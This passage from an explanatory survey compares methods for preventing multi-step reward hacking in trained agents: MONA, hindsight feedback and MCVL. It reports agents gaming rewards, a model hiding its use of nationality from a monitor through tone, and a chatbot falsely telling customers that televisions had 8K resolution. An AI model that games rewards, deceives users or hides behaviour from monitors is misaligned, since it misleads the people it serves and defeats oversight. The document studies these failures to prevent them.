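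In the released data for neural networks trained with PPO, ordinary training ended with 91.5% reward hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, although only two of the three runs learned to hack. MONA ended with no hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the MONA result from the same data. When MONA training started from a policy that always hacked, the policy unlearned the behaviour.

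Together the tests are good evidence that a short horizon removes this kind of incentive, but weaker evidence about realistic tasks, because two of the environments have only two steps and the third is a small grid with a forecast built from the right answer.

### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA will usually collect less of the measured reward than one trained on whole episodes. In the three tests, the extra reward came from cheating, so losing it was an improvement. But MONA would also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought this winning move was a blunder. In 2025, the researchers meant MONA mainly for later systems whose exploits people might be unable to detect, and did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

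MONA's performance loss in practice is uncertain. David Lindner, one of the method's developers, told Filan in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* that he expects a moderate loss, because people can recognise good research proposals that they would not have thought of themselves. Filan suggested training a Go program with approval from a model as strong as a good amateur and measuring how far the program surpasses that model. Lindner liked the idea, but neither had such a result to report. Lindner also thought that collecting approval probably takes more resources than the simpler training saves.

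The developer has to decide how long a step should be. A longer step gives the agent more room to find good strategies, but also to cheat within the step. Lindner's rule is to choose the longest step in which the agent could not cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people could not undo. A shorter horizon can sometimes perform better. In a small example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

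### Where MONA fails

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected output, though a penalty for long programs discouraged this. A chatbot could likewise flatter a user in one reply. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

A short horizon also does not rule out multi-step exploits that begin by chance. If the first step of an exploit earns approval for some other reason, the agent may take it and then find the remaining steps within its horizon. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than deliberate planning. They add that MONA affects only the incentives in its own stage of training, so a model may still pursue exploits because of a tendency it acquired elsewhere.

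The most important failure occurs when outcomes leak into the approval. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval, from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer judges whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next.
3. A more capable predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast.
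4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and uses the resulting reward.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real environment, which turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

The main experiments used the second design. A later version of the loan task had a frozen copy of the model make the decision, and used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. A prediction market could fail similarly if traders noticed the hidden signal and correctly predicted a high reward.

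Filan questioned how much of the success in the programming task came from MONA. If trivial tests are correct, they should receive the same first-step reward as thorough ones, so nothing stops the agent from writing them. Lindner replied that the rating model probably favoured more thorough tests even though its instructions covered only correctness. The researchers had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. The experiment therefore shows that MONA removes the incentive to write trivial tests, but the preference for thorough ones may have come from the rating model.

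Filan also raised AI researcher Richard Ngo's objection that an overseer who imagines the future can be wrong about it. For example, an agent might write the opening of a novel that will turn into propaganda for AI, and the overseer might approve it because they imagine a finished book that sells well. Lindner agreed that such a strategy could score best under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to produce it because its early steps would usually look odd and earn less approval.

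Lindner and Filan disagree about how often an overseer will foresee the high reward but not the trick. This is the dangerous case, because an overseer who doesn't foresee the reward has no reason to approve the early step, and one who foresees both will reject it. Lindner considers the case rare. Filan thinks it could be common when the agent sets up something opaque, such as a company or another program, with a goal the overseer can check but methods the overseer can't predict.

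Heath began testing approval from imperfect models. One classifier estimates the probability that an action belongs to the intended behaviour, another estimates the probability that it belongs to the camera trick, and the reward is the difference between them. The best run with these learned approvals had no reward hacking but only 11.9% intended behaviour. It used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath attributes the poor result to too little training. The short training also makes the absence of hacking weak evidence of safety, because an agent that has barely learned to move a box has had little chance to learn a longer trick.

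### Feedback after the consequences

The opposite approach is to wait and judge an action by its results. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) applies it to chatbots that advise customers. Developers commonly train such chatbots on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A customer who rates the advice at the end of the chat has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can make that prediction too optimistic.

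In formal terms, let $s$ be the state of the world, such as what a television can actually do, and let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the chat. Let $U(s,z)$ be the value of the customer's resulting decisions. An immediate rating estimates

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[U(s,z)\right],$$

where $b(\cdot \mid z)$ is the customer's belief about the world. The chatbot can raise this number by changing the belief. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) instead draws $s$ from a separate model of the world that does not take the chat as an input. The chat can then affect the result only through what the customer does. The world model may contain errors, but the chatbot cannot make them larger by talking.

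In training, a simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy. A world model then simulates the outcome and reveals, for example, whether the product meets the customer's requirement. Finally, an evaluator compares two such interactions and picks the better one. Liang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, for all three roles. They collected 10,000 comparisons and trained two smaller Llama models on them.

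In their shop, the customer chooses among three products or buys nothing. The true utility is 0 for no purchase and −1 for a product that doesn't meet the customer's requirement. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying \$500 when \$400 would have been enough gives 0.8. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. One model told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight feedback, both satisfaction and true utility rose, and the model trained this way truthfully said that no option met the requirement.

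Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people across ten shopping scenarios. Half the participants used each model.

| Measure | Immediate feedback (RLHF) | Hindsight feedback (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to return the product | 0.64 | 0.23 |

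People were almost equally satisfied at first, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have missed the difference. The study is strong evidence that hindsight helps in this shop. It does not test training on human judgements, because the training feedback came from a language model. The participants also received their requirements from the researchers and read answers the models had written in advance.

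Hindsight would solve the button problem if the evaluator waited for the next episode, because a press would then score −9. It would not help with harms that occur after the simulation ends. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, complex processes may need simulations that adapt to each case.

Farquhar and colleagues object that evaluating actions in hindsight restores the incentive for multi-step reward hacking. In their loan experiment, the exploit returned once approval depended on later decisions. The shop results are consistent with this because the two tasks corrupt different parts of the evaluation. In the shop task, a chatbot can mislead a customer about a television's resolution but cannot change the resolution, so the outcome is a better guide than the customer's expectation. In the loan task, the outcome rewards the use of nationality, so it is safer to judge the decision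 before the outcome is known. Hindsight also fails when the agent has changed the person judging it, as when a recommender turns its user into a conspiracy theorist.

### Filtering what the agent learns from

Another method leaves the timing of the reward alone and controls which experiences enter the training data. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, start with a set of experiences that contain no reward hacking. From these the agent learns a reward model $\hat{R}$ and Q-values. The method, MCVL, then checks new experiences as follows:

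1. If the reward for a new step is close to the reward model's prediction, the agent stores the step and learns from it as usual.
2. If the reward is surprising, the system makes two copies of the agent. One trains for a set number of updates with the new step in its data, and the other trains equally long without it.
3. The system simulates both resulting policies for $n$ steps and scores them with the agent's current reward model and Q-values:

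$$\hat{G} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \hat{R}(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n).$$

4. It keeps the new step if learning from it does not lower the average score. Otherwise, it discards the step and restarts the episode.

The system uses the current reward model to score a policy change before the surprising reward can alter that model. In one test, diamonds earn 1 and rocks earn −1, but a switch makes each rock appear worth 10. A policy that learns from the altered reward collects rocks. The agent's existing reward model still assigns diamonds the higher reward, so this policy scores lower and the system rejects the change.

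Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs each. In all seven, agents trained with it finished performing comparably to agents trained on the true reward. One robot arm could earn an unintended bonus of 50 by staying in a small region for 15 frames in a row. This bonus depends on history because a single frame does not show how long the arm has been there.

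A simpler agent, which had no checks and kept using the reward model trained on the initial data, did nearly as well. It also matched the true-reward agent on five of the seven tasks. It failed where the reward model contained errors, so the checks mattered most there. With the checks, training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

The method has a guarantee, but it depends on the accuracy of the score. If the score is within $\epsilon$ of the true return for both policies, accepting a step lowers the true return by at most $2\epsilon$ compared with leaving it out. When the simulation is exact, the error satisfies

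$$\epsilon \le e_R\left(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}\right) + e_Q\,\gamma^n.$$

Here $e_R$ is the reward model's largest error and $e_Q$ is the largest error in the Q-values, both measured against the true reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $n = 10$, $e_R = 0.1$ and $e_Q = 1$, the bound on $\epsilon$ is about 1, so an accepted step could cause a loss of up to 2. The guarantee covers one decision at a time, and small losses could add up over many decisions.

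The initial data are the hardest requirement to meet. For the robots, random behaviour was enough because it rarely triggered the bonuses. For the grid worlds, the researchers built safe versions without the exploit, which requires knowing the exploit in advance. In one grid world, 300 training steps in the safe version were enough to prevent hacking in every run, but without any training there, the method gave no protection. Most tests also used the true environment for the simulations. In a task where a bucket makes every tomato appear watered, the method worked only with a simulation that tracked the tomatoes' real condition.

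MCVL will also accept an exploit that the initial rewards already favour, such as Opryshko and colleagues' example of the boat that circles to collect power-ups. The corridor robot that earns 1 for every arrival at cell 5 has the same problem, because its reward model would learn to reward those arrivals and would therefore score the short loop highly.

### Choosing among the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it leaves open | Does it stop the costly button press? |
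|---|---|---|---|
| Training with $\gamma = 0$ | A useful reward at every step, and estimates that earlier actions do not distort | Harm after the step, and selection among learners by long-run score | No |
| Context swapping | Several similar environments that do not affect each other | Changes in users, as in the news simulation | No |
| MONA | Forecasts that do not depend on outcomes, and steps short enough to judge | Cheating within one step, and plans that mislead the overseer | Yes, if the overseer foresees the cost |
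| Hindsight feedback | Outcomes that people can observe or simulate and the agent cannot corrupt | Tampering with outcomes, and harm after the feedback | Yes, if the feedback includes the next episode |
| MCVL | Initial data without hacking, and a way to simulate policies | Exploits that the initial reward already favours | No, if it scores each episode separately |

The choice between MONA and hindsight depends on whether the forecast or the outcome is easier to corrupt. Hindsight suits a shopping assistant whose claims a customer can check against the product. For an agent that can edit its own tests, MONA is a better fit if a reviewer can recognise a suspicious edit before seeing the test results.

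A developer who trains with MONA can still measure later outcomes, as long as those measurements are left out of the reward. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, because the behaviour that survives is the kind the monitor misses. In the loan task, the monitor detected almost no problem once it was part of the reward. The researchers found the hidden use of nationality with a separate test, in which they changed one word in each application and checked whether the decision changed.
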